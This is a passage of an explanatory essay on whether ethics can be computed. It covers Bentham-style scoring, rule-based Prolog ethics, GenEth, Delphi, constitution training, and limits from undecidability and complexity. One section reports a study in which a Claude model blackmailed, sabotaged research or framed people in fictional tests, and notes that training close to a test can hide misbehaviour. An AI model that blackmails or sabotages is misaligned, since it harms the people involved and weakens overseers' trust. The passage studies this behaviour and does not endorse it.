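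The Catholic Church's reason depends even less on how well machines perform. The Holy See's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) treats intelligence as part of what it means for humans to be made in the image of God. UISG (2025), an association of leaders of Catholic women's orders, summarises the note as saying that AI should complement human intelligence and never replace relationships between people, and that no machine should ever decide to take a human life. Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments* (Hale, 2026) reports that in August of that year the pope called it a serious problem that people are entrusting decisions about human life to machines. More accurate weapons would not answer this objection. Having an officer approve a list of forty targets without considering any of them would not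 answer it either, since the machine would in effect have chosen who died.

When the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November 2026 for humans always to keep control of AI, he was worried that it may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Having a doctor approve each scan would do almost nothing to address that risk. Burnham wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and Moor's example of the cars gives no reason to give up that power. Keeping it takes more than a stop button, because somebody has to notice that the system has gone wrong, and a hospital that no longer employs anyone who can read an X-ray may not be able to manage with the software switched off.

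## How could ethics be computed?

A machine that weighs one person's safety against another's wishes needs a procedure for doing so, even if people can overrule its decisions. The claim that ethics is computable could mean that a machine could give the right verdicts, that it could reach them by weighing the considerations that make them right, or that it could understand those considerations.

Suppose a care home has a machine that dispenses pills and alerts a nurse whenever a patient refuses one. If missing any of those pills would be dangerous, every alert may be right, even though the machine doesn't compare reasons for and against sending it. A more complex machine might compare the harm of missing a particular pill with the patient's wish to be left alone, and alert the nurse only if the harm mattered more. Neither machine would need to understand what it is like to be ill or to be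 pestered about taking pills.

The claims that a machine reaches the right moral verdicts, that it weighs the right considerations, and that it understands ethics need different evidence. People can check its verdicts against answers they are already confident of. To find out whether it weighs the right considerations, they can change one fact at a time and see whether the verdict changes exactly when it should. There is no agreed test for understanding. An algorithm that always finishes with the right answer would establish only the claim about verdicts. Moor's explicit ethical agent also has to weigh considerations, but it doesn't need the consciousness of a full ethical agent.

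### Adding up pleasure and pain

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, thought the right act was the one that produced the most happiness. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) he explained how to measure it. The value of a pleasure or pain to one person depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Two more factors are fecundity, the chance that a pleasure or pain will lead to more of the same kind, and purity, the chance that it won't lead to the opposite. The seventh is extent, the number of people affected.

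To judge an act, Bentham would start with one of the people it affects most directly. He would add up the pleasures it would bring that person, immediately and later, and subtract the pains. He would then do the same for everyone else affected and add the results. The instruction to count later pleasures and pains has no stopping point, which is a serious obstacle for a computer.

Bentham wanted people to keep this procedure in view, though he didn't expect them to follow it fully before every moral judgment. He thought their judgments would be more exact the closer they came to it. He also argued that people already reason this way about property, because the price of land depends on how long the buyer will have it, how certain they are to get it and how soon. But he admitted that the price doesn't reflect the intensity of the buyer's pleasure, which nobody can estimate without knowing how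 the buyer will use the land. His own procedure requires an estimate of intensity for every person affected.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program that does a simplified version of the sum. For each possible action, the user enters the people affected and roughly estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result will be for each person and how likely it is. JEREMY scores pleasure from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two scores for each person, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

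The woman whose father has dementia and leaves the house at night could use it to compare hiding a tracker in his coat with hiring a live-in carer. She might expect the tracker to bother her father only if he finds it, which is unlikely. A carer would probably be company for him, but her brother would dislike paying half the cost.

| Person | Hidden tracker | Live-in carer |
|---|---|---|
| Father | −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
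| Daughter | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Brother | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Total | 1.9 | 1.3 |

JEREMY would recommend the tracker, largely because her father probably won't find out about it. If he were very likely to find out, the tracker's total would fall to 1.3 and the program would treat the two options as equally right. Hiding the tracker from him therefore raises its total, though most people would think that hiding it makes using it worse.

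The arithmetic is easy, but the daughter first has to decide which options to enter, and she may not think to include asking her father what he wants. She also has to decide whose feelings count and estimate how strong they will be. Using the program also means assuming that a 2 for her is the same amount of happiness as a 2 for her brother, and that only happiness matters.

Anderson and colleagues defend the method by arguing that a machine could follow Bentham's theory at least as well as a person with the same information. People tend to estimate instead of calculating, favour themselves and their friends, and overlook some of their options, whereas a programmer can make a machine calculate strictly and impartially. This is a reasonable defence of the machine, but it doesn't show that the theory is right. Anderson and colleagues themselves rejected the theory because it could permit killing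 one person to save five. It met their requirements of consistency, completeness and practicality, but not their requirement that an ethical theory agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

If Bentham was right that only happiness matters in itself, a program like JEREMY, which weighs only happiness, would reach good verdicts given good estimates. But better estimates of happiness won't help if the father's consent also matters in itself.

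### Rules with exceptions

A rule against deceiving people would forbid the hidden tracker without any arithmetic. But rules also bring difficulties, which *Is Computer Ethics Computable?* (Lanzarone and Gobbo, 2008) illustrates with Asimov's stories. A robot that must not injure people has to decide whether hurting someone's feelings is an injury. Rules also have exceptions, and some exceptions have exceptions. For example, hurting people is wrong except in self-defence, and self-defence is no excuse if it is out of proportion to the attack.

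In 1797 Immanuel Kant argued that lying is always wrong, even to save a friend from a possible murderer. The French writer Benjamin Constant had objected that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible, and most later critics have agreed with Constant.

Ordinary logic isn't well suited to rules with exceptions, because once a conclusion follows from some facts, adding more facts never removes it. A rule that bans vehicles from a park, for example, doesn't apply to a fire engine on its way to a fire. Nobody can list every exception in advance, but a program can treat a case as ordinary unless it can prove otherwise, and withdraw its conclusion if new information shows that the case is an exception. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning.

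Lanzarone and Gobbo demonstrate it with a short program in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. It has two rules:

- An agent's behaviour is wrong if the agent does something that has a bad effect, and the program can't prove that the agent is an exception.
- An agent is an exception if the agent is reacting to something that gives an acceptable motive, and the program can't prove that the motive is out of proportion to what provoked it.

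The program also contains the facts that injuring and lying both cause damage and that damage is bad. It accepts violent self-defence as a motive in response to a physical attack, and saving a friend's life as a motive when the friend is falsely accused. It treats violent self-defence as out of proportion to a verbal insult. The program uses these rules and facts to judge five agents.

| Agent | Act | Reacting to | Acceptable motive listed? | Verdict |
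|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Injures | A gentle invitation | No | Wrong |
| 2 | Injures | A physical attack | Yes, self-defence | Not wrong |
| 3 | Injures | A verbal insult | No | Wrong |
| 4 | Lies | A valid accusation | No | Wrong |
| 5 | Lies | A false accusation against a friend | Yes, saving the friend's life | Not wrong |

Adding a fact can make the program withdraw a verdict, and nobody has to delete or rewrite anything. For example, the program no longer classes agent 4's lie as wrong if someone adds that a valid accusation can also give an acceptable motive (saving a friend's life), because it can then prove that agent 4 is an exception. But the new fact doesn't mention agent 4, so it would also excuse anyone else who lied in response to a valid accusation.

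Lanzarone and Gobbo describe agent 3 as an exception to an exception, meaning that self-defence would excuse the injury, except that the injury is out of proportion to an insult. The program gives the right verdict on agent 3 without checking proportion, which is supposed to justify that verdict. It looks for an acceptable motive for reacting to an insult, finds none and stops. Deleting the fact about proportion would therefore leave the verdict unchanged. The test of proportion would matter only if someone first listed self-defence as an acceptable motive for reacting to an insult.

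Agent 2's case shows another gap, which is that the rule for exceptions doesn't specify which of an agent's acts the motive excuses. If agent 2 had also told an unrelated lie, the rule would excuse that lie too because of the attack.

A programmer could fix these problems in a few lines, and Lanzarone and Gobbo meant the program only as an illustration. Still, its results depend heavily on which facts nobody has entered. When no motive is listed, the agent is in the wrong, but when nothing is listed about proportion, the response is assumed to be proportionate. If a slap counts as a physical attack, the program would excuse someone who responded to it with a serious injury, unless someone had entered a fact marking that response as out of proportion. All of the program's ethical content comes from whoever writes the rules and facts, and a person also has to describe each new case in the program's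 terms.

For vague terms, Lanzarone and Gobbo suggest learning from earlier cases. Given a case involving a gun, a program can derive a rule about weapons. It can then extend the rule to all dangerous objects, including poison, but only if someone has specified that the two classes are compatible in this way. Another technique is reasoning by analogy, which is riskier. In one of their examples, John hates George, has a weapon and kills him. Anne hates Joe and has a weapon, so the program infers that Anne kills Joe, although those facts are not enough to accuse her.

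Examples cannot fully replace rules, either. Lanzarone and Gobbo borrow an illustration from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which one parent tells a child that men and boys must take off their hats in church, and another takes off his own hat and tells the child to watch. Hart thought both methods left room for doubt. The child who watches may wonder, for instance, whether it matters which hand the parent uses.

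### Principles learned from cases

After rejecting Bentham's theory, Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. Any of these can give way to a stronger duty, but Ross left it to intuition to decide which is stronger in a particular case. Anderson and colleagues tried to supply a procedure by having a program learn it from cases on which ethicists agree.

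Their early program, MedEthEx, dealt with patients who refuse treatment. In one training case, a patient with a probably fatal infection refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The ethicists judged that the health worker should accept the decision because the patient understands it and has made it freely. From four training cases, MedEthEx learned a principle that covered all 18 possible cases of this type.

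Its successor, GenEth, starts without a list of duties and builds one by questioning an ethicist. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) gives the full method, and their earlier paper, *GENETH* (2013), works through an example in which a machine reminds a patient to take medicine and the patient refuses. The machine can notify an overseer, such as a doctor, or leave the patient alone.

In the first case, missing the medicine would harm the patient, and the ethicist's answer is to notify the overseer. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm. It scores notifying as 1 on that duty and not notifying as −1, a difference of 2.

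In the second case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist would not notify anyone. Since the action the ethicist prefers has less benefit, GenEth suggests a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, so the program changes it to a duty to maximise benefit. The preferred action now does worse on the only duty involved, so GenEth prompts the ethicist for another relevant duty. The ethicist answers that not notifying respects the patient's autonomy.

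The third medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist would notify the overseer. So far, this case has the same scores as the second but the opposite answer. GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist resolves it by widening the benefit scale from between −1 and 1 to between −2 and 2.

In the fourth case the benefit is again small, but the patient doesn't respond at all. The ethicist would notify the overseer, which contradicts the second case. This time the ethicist adds a new consideration, interaction with the patient.

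The table gives the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying, with zero wherever *GENETH* mentions no difference.

| Case | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Interaction | Ethicist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if missed | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
| Small benefit | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | Don't notify |
| Large benefit | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
| Small benefit, no response | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | Notify |

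To learn a principle, GenEth begins with one on which every action is preferable to every other. It reverses each of the ethicist's answers to get a wrong answer, and raises the thresholds in the principle until it accepts none of the wrong ones. If this also excludes a right answer, GenEth adds another set of thresholds to cover it. In the final principle, one action is preferable to the other if any of these holds:

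- it scores at least 1 higher on avoiding harm;
- it scores at least 1 higher on interaction;
- it scores at least 3 higher on benefit;
- it scores no more than 1 lower on avoiding harm, autonomy and interaction, and no more than 3 lower on benefit.

Not notifying is preferred in the second case under the last condition, because it scores 2 lower on benefit, 2 higher on autonomy and the same on the rest. Notifying is preferred in the third case because it scores 4 higher on benefit. The machine can report which condition it used and which cases that condition came from, so a nurse who disagrees can see what to dispute.

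Anderson and Anderson had the program GenEth learn principles in four areas, then put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who always agreed with it; excluding that person, the figure is 85 per cent. Most of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question. But 60 per cent of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, so only the remaining 40 per cent tested whether its principles extended to new cases.

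A principle learned from cases can fail on a new one. From six cases about driving, GenEth learned when software should take control of a car from the driver. Under that principle, an action is preferable if it does better at either staying in lane or preventing a collision. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a bale of hay, and the software could keep the car in its lane only by hitting the bale. Each action is then preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson claim consistency only for the training cases, and expect further cases to refine the principle. An ethicist could add this case, but someone would have to think of it before it happened on the road.

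GenEth comes closer than JEREMY to weighing the considerations that ethicists cite, including some that have nothing to do with happiness. The ethicist supplies those considerations, the scores and the right answers. Once the machine is in use, a person or program must also convert a patient's actual refusal into scores. The reminder example scores autonomy only as respected or not, so it treats a patient who has thought carefully about refusing the same as one who is confused.

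Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to relying on ethicists' intuitions at all. They argue that irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions, and that GenEth can't help where ethicists disagree. The Andersons would keep machines out of such decisions, but Hooker and Kim point out that a machine may be unable to avoid them, since doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reply for a car in traffic, but a weaker one for a pill dispenser, which can usually call someone.

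They also argue that GenEth can't protect autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false evidence against an innocent manager to raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders benefit, they say, the program would need to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the gain. This would be a strong objection to JEREMY, which adds everything up. GenEth compares each duty with its own threshold, so given suitable training cases, it could learn a principle on which no benefit justifies framing an innocent person.

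Hooker and Kim would instead derive rules from a requirement of consistency, in the tradition of Kant. A man who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it has to accept that these reasons would justify anyone in stealing one. But if everyone with those reasons did so, the shop would lock its watches away and he could no longer get away with it, so his reasons are inconsistent with everyone acting on them.

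The ethical content here comes from the demand for consistency, but a person has to state the reasons. Hooker and Kim describe an ambulance driver who uses his siren to get to an appointment with his boss. If his plan covers only appointments with bosses in heavy traffic, it passes the test because few drivers would ever act on it. Hooker and Kim argue that his real reason is to be on time for something important, and a plan that broad fails. They are probably right, but someone has to make that judgment before a program can apply the test.

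### Learning from judgments and texts

Writing out features and scores for every kind of case would take a very long time, and language models offer a way to avoid it. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, a model trained on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments of everyday situations. Users typed in a situation and got back a short verdict. Delphi could take account of context that nobody had labelled. For example, its verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save your child is okay, and killing a bear to please your child is wrong.

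In the developers' own test, people approved of about 92 per cent of Delphi's verdicts. But users soon found that it approved of genocide "if it makes everybody happy" and rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. In ordinary conversation, that phrase usually goes with something harmless, and Delphi had probably learned the association without learning what genocide does to people. Its ethical content came from the people whose judgments it learned and the developers who chose the examples. A person still had to recognise which of its verdicts were absurd.

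Delphi is now mainly of historical interest, because developers train current language models on far more text and often on written principles too. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a document that explains how the company wants Claude to act and why. The constitution relies mostly on explanation and judgment, but it contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

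In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons make a difference. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, fictional situations in which it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. On average, it did so 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its behaviour in terms of its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The pattern was similar when each set had the same number of examples, so the quantity of training doesn't explain the difference.

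A different kind of training used examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice that fitted the constitution. This reduced the rate to about 1 per cent, although the AI in the examples faced no dilemma itself and took no action. The training used 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas training on situations like the test needed about 85 million to do as well. The model trained on advice also did best in a separate assessment of misbehaviour.

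Most of this improvement depended on one step, in which Claude reread each piece of advice alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent. The ethical content therefore came partly from the people who wrote the constitution and partly from an AI's interpretation of it.

Models also learn ethics from ordinary text, for better or worse. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude had learned from science fiction how an AI in a dramatic story is likely to behave. They trained a model on documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on stories in which AIs behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

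These experiments suggest that reasons help a model judge unfamiliar situations well. They don't show that the model weighs the reasons it gives, because the reasons in the training examples were explanations addressed to the user. One result suggests that it doesn't weigh them: before this extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the situation had a name other than Claude. An agent that was weighing the harm of sabotage would have no reason to decide differently because of a name.

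Good results in one test may also be a poor guide to behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned from examples close to the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on situations like the test, because this makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. People therefore still have to write the principles, decide which behaviour to test and look for situations where the training has failed.

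Of the methods described here, training on texts covers the widest range of cases and is the hardest to inspect. Unlike GenEth, where a nurse can find the line in the principle that led to an alert, a language model has no such line. A low rate of blackmail also can't show whether the model understands what it writes about suffering or deceit.

### The part that is left over

Lanzarone and Gobbo provisionally concluded that computer ethics, by which they mean ethics for machines, is uncomputable in general because no finite set of axioms seems able to capture it. The lack of a finite set isn't enough to show this, though ethics might be uncomputable for other reasons. Some mathematical theories need infinitely many axioms, yet a computer can answer every question in them, because a short program can generate the axioms as required.

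The more useful part of their conclusion is that people can formalise some of ethics by combining rules with learning from experience, and that trying may reveal what the rest is like. They took the idea from a 1948 report by Turing, who called finite rules "discipline" and whatever else intelligence needs "initiative". He described initiative as a residue that researchers should identify in people and then try to copy in machines.

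Trying to compute ethics can be informative even when the program is crude. Until GenEth reported a contradiction, the ethicist had no reason to distinguish a patient who refuses a pill from one who doesn't answer. A nurse would probably check on the silent patient without ever having put that difference into words.

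## Do undecidability and computational complexity rule out a moral machine?

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly answer certain clear yes-or-no questions in every case. Some writers have concluded that no machine could always act rightly, because some moral choices depend on such questions. Others argue that a machine could answer moral questions in principle but would take far too long. The mathematics behind both arguments is sound, so the dispute is about how much of ethics it applies to.

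### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, for instance because they keep repeating the same step. The halting problem is to work out which will happen, for any program and any input. Running the program and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a program that is still going after a year might finish the next day or never. If a checker always got this right, a programmer could use it to build a contrary program. The contrary program would take the text of any program and use the checker to predict whether that program would finish with its own text as input. If the checker predicted that it would finish, the contrary program would run forever, and otherwise the contrary program would stop. Given its own text, the contrary program would therefore do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so no such checker can exist, however fast computers become.

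### The engineer and the robot guard

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, built a moral dilemma on this result. A railway wants to install software to control its points. The engineer who wrote it is a villain who says she has reformed, and a robot guard must decide whether to release her and let her install it. The robot should keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a train towards people working on the track, and release her otherwise. She hands over all her code, which is deterministic, so one choice is clearly right and the robot has all the information that determines which.

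Englert and colleagues proved that the robot's problem is still undecidable if the engineer also promises that her software always finishes in a time proportional to the length of its input. For any program, the engineer can write control software that takes an input of length *n*, imitates the first *n* steps of that program, and stops. It sends a train towards the workers only if the imitated program finished within those steps. The control software always finishes within the promised time, and it is dangerous on some input exactly when the imitated program eventually finishes. A robot that could judge all such software could therefore solve the halting problem.

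So any algorithm for judging control software will give a wrong answer, or no answer, about some of it. The proof doesn't show that the robot would fail on the particular software this engineer brings, and Englert and colleagues make no claim about how a human guard would do. The proof also doesn't show that moral judgment is uncomputable. They tell the robot what to do if the software is safe and what to do if it is dangerous, but the robot can't always work out whether the software is in fact safe.

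To get around this problem, Englert and colleagues also recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software does what it should. Checking a finished proof is routine, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. If the robot refused to install anything without such a proof, it would reject some safe software but install dangerous software only if the proof had left out a danger.

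They feared that governments would misuse their theorem to excuse an autonomous weapon's war crime as provably unavoidable, and they supported a ban on such weapons. The excuse would be poor, because a weapon that can't determine whether a target is legitimate can hold its fire.

### The drone and the checking machine

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, used the halting problem to argue against explicit ethical agents that learn their principles from examples. In the paper's scenario, a drone is on its way to bomb aircraft at a military base. It is committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. Civilians then gather near the aircraft, perhaps as human shields. The drone's computer starts to recalculate, but the drone stays on course until it reaches a new decision. If the calculation never finishes, the drone will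 bomb the civilians without having decided to.

Passamonti imagines a second computer, a "Moral Checking Machine", that would predict whether a drone's computer will reach a decision. No such checker can work for every program, because the halting problem is undecidable. Passamonti requires a moral agent to be certain of reaching a decision in every situation, so the drone doesn't qualify as one.

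This proves less than Passamonti claims. No checker can tell for every program whether it will finish, but people can often prove that a particular program does, and engineers can write one so that it must. The drone stays on course by default because somebody designed it that way. A timer could instead abort the attack if the drone's computer hadn't decided within two seconds. That would guarantee a decision, but not that the decision is good. Developers of language models similarly cap the length of the models' answers.

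Passamonti also assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision, even if only to carry on. But an operator might freeze, or argue with a superior until it was too late. The halting problem also doesn't explain why learned principles should be worse than written rules, since it applies to programs of both kinds. Passamonti suggests that rule-based machines may be more predictable, but leaves them for further study. The difference is that nobody can easily read what a trained system has learned, which is a serious difficulty, but one that comes from how people build these systems and not from Turing's theorem.

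### How often the limit matters

Moor noted that the halting problem seems to limit people too, and he thought computers would probably be better than people at working out whether complicated programs finish. Nobody has proved that human thought is subject to the same limit, and Englert and colleagues leave the question open. But programmers often miss errors in their own code, which gives little reason to think that people could judge every possible program.

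An undecidable problem can still have many easy cases. For example, a program with no loops or other repetition always finishes. Englert and colleagues warn that it is hard to say whether an algorithm could handle "most" programs, because there are infinitely many and the proportion depends on how one encodes them. But the robot guard only has to deal with the software people bring it. It can also answer "I can't tell". An algorithm with that option never has to be wrong, though it must give that answer for some programs.

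A problem also needs infinitely many cases to be undecidable. For any finite list of yes-or-no questions, some table contains all the right answers, and an algorithm could look them up. The problem is decidable even if nobody knows how to fill in the table. A pill dispenser that distinguishes a million kinds of refusal could in principle use such a table. A general-purpose assistant would need a table too long to store or search, so it would be limited by storage space and computing time.

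### Thirty aid projects

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the time needed to solve a computable problem matters for philosophy as well as in practice, including for what counts as rational behaviour in economics. Stenseke (2023) applied the same approach to moral theories in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*.

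Stenseke introduces the difficulty with a salad bar, where two delicious ingredients can taste awful together. A charity choosing among 30 aid projects may have a similar problem. A clinic does more good if somebody also digs a well nearby, and free food shipments can ruin the farmers an irrigation project is meant to help. The charity therefore can't just score each project separately and add up the scores.

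One project gives one possible choice, apart from doing nothing. Two projects give three combinations, three give seven, and *n* give 2ⁿ − 1. For 30 projects that is 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take 34 years to assess at one a second. A computer that assessed a billion a second would need about a second, but each extra project doubles the work.

| Projects | Combinations | At one a second | At a billion a second |
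|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 17 minutes | A millionth of a second |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | 34 years | 1 second |
| 50 | About 1.1 million billion | 36 million years | 13 days |
| 60 | About 1.2 billion billion | 37 billion years | 37 years |

If the projects didn't affect one another, the charity could assess each one separately and fund every project that did more good than harm. That would take 30 assessments, and 60 projects would take only twice as many. If the order in which the projects start also matters, the search gets even longer. Four projects, for example, give 15 combinations but 64 ordered plans.

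### Three kinds of moral theory

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that meet this standard. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence is hard. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with the data could quickly check a list of 300 names, but nobody knows how to find such a list much faster than by trying every group of 300.

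A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are different, no algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

Stenseke examined tasks a machine might have to perform under consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, deontologists by rules or duties, and virtue ethicists by the character behind them.

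| Theory | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Choose one act, knowing how good each outcome would be | Easy |
| Consequentialism | Choose the best combination of acts that affect one another | Up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check |
| Consequentialism | Work out how likely an outcome is from a network of causes | NP-hard in general, even to approximate |
| Consequentialism | Plan for an unlimited future in a world the machine can only partly observe | Undecidable |
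| Deontology | Apply a stored rule to a case the machine recognises | Easy |
| Deontology | Find strategies that nobody would gain by abandoning alone and that bring the greatest total benefit | NP-hard |
| Virtue ethics | Learn good behaviour from experience | Can take too many examples, or fail if they are unrepresentative |

Rules reduce the computation needed for ethical decisions, but by less than they seem to. A rule against harming others is useful only to a machine that can recognise harm. A self-driving car mostly has to avoid collisions, but a robot in a classroom could harm children in countless ways. Someone also had to work out which rules are good.

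The Golden Rule, to treat others as you would like them to treat you, has a similar problem. A machine could quickly compare each possible act with one person's preferences, but a judge who considered only their own preferences would never send anyone to prison, because they wouldn't want to be imprisoned. Considering everyone's preferences takes only somewhat more calculation but far more knowledge, because the machine has to find out what all those people want.

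Stenseke treats virtue ethics mainly as a matter of learning. A machine that learns by trial and error may have to try a very large number of actions before it finds a good one, and some errors are unacceptable, such as a care robot letting several fires happen in order to learn how to deal with them.

Limited computing power can also improve behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Perfectly rational players who both know that they will play exactly 100 rounds will betray each other in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. The same reasoning then applies to round 99, and so on back to the first. Stenseke cites a 1985 result by Abraham Neyman that cooperation can be stable if the players have too little memory to count the rounds.

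### Perfect machines and good-enough machines

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is right if a perfect machine has to find the best answer, in a reasonable time, to every problem that could arise under a moral theory. Some of the results depend on P and NP being different. The result about combinations doesn't, because if the values follow no pattern, the best combination might always be one the machine hasn't checked yet.

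The values of real projects usually do follow a pattern. Suppose the 30 projects are spread over six villages, with five in each, and affect one another only within a village. If money is no constraint, the charity can find the best overall plan by choosing the best combination for each village separately. Each village has 31 combinations, so the charity has to assess 186 in total, which takes about three minutes at one a second.

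Even without a pattern, finding a fairly good combination is much easier than finding the best. If the charity assesses 500 random combinations, which takes just over eight minutes, there is more than a 99 per cent chance that at least one is among the best 1 per cent. But that 1 per cent contains over ten million combinations, and the best of them could still save many more lives than the one the charity finds.

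Some problems have approximation algorithms, which guarantee an answer within a certain distance of the best, such as at least half the possible benefit. Stenseke mostly sets them aside, because somebody would have to justify how close is close enough, and because some problems are intractable even to approximate. The standard does need to be justified, but that is an ethical question people face with or without a computer. A charity that chooses a good plan in a week and then starts digging wells has probably acted better than one still searching for the best plan a year later.

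Many moral theories also require only that an act be acceptable, not that it be the best. Stenseke correctly replies that someone must still define what is acceptable, but a machine can often check that a plan breaks no promises without comparing it with every other plan.

Philosophers often hold that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do something impossible. Stenseke suggests that tractability limits which problems a moral theory can reasonably require anyone to solve. If so, neither a person nor a machine has a duty to find the best of a billion billion combinations in an afternoon. But the limit depends on who or what is solving the problem. A computer that can check every combination of 30 projects in a second can be expected to find the best one, even though a person with a notepad can't.

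The principle lowers what we can demand of an agent, but a plan can be the best even if nobody can find it. A machine that always did as well as it could might therefore be beyond criticism and still let people die whom a better plan would have saved. Stenseke's results rule out a machine that always finds the best plan, but not one that always does as well as it can.

Many moral problems are also too small for undecidability or computational complexity to matter. When an intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients, a computer can compare the few options instantly. The difficulty there was choosing between three rankings, and a faster computer wouldn't help with that choice.

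### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, computer scientists revised the part of this picture that concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in NP. The task is to decide whether any set of choices satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition offers up to three ways to satisfy it, such as "fund the well, or fund the clinic, or don't fund the road". In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of yes-or-no choices and *c* is some fixed number above zero.

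The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation the same month, and both companies produced proofs that a computer can check. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) presented a simpler refutation a month later.

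Fortnow explained the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^(*kn* log log *n* / √(log *n*)) for some constant *k*. The exponent shrinks relative to *n* as *n* increases, so the running time grows more slowly than any exponential 2^(*cn*) with *c* > 0, but still faster than any polynomial. Because *k* is unspecified, the formula doesn't show that the algorithm would save time on problems of practical size.

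The refutation removes the main reason to believe that 3-SAT and many problems like it need exponential time. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard, and those results are now unsupported, though not necessarily false. One can no longer argue that a moral problem must take exponential time because 3-SAT does. Stenseke assumed only that P and NP are different, so the NP-hardness results still hold. But Stenseke also describes every problem outside polynomial time as growing at least exponentially, and 3-SAT is now a counterexample if it is outside P.

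Whether P equals NP is an open question. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation. He raised it to 96 in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related conjecture about algebraic calculations. Fortnow also believes P and NP differ, and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He argues that the answer may matter less in practice than it seems, because P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing software works well on the problems people care about.

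The new algorithm doesn't help with every problem in NP. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of n cities, still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. The algorithm also doesn't help a charity whose projects combine in arbitrary ways, because the charity would still have to check every combination. Even a fast algorithm that proved P equal to NP would help the charity only if a short formula or program gave the value of each combination. Faster algorithms don't affect Turing's theorem, because it doesn't depend on how long an algorithm takes.

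### What the limits mean for substitutes and aids

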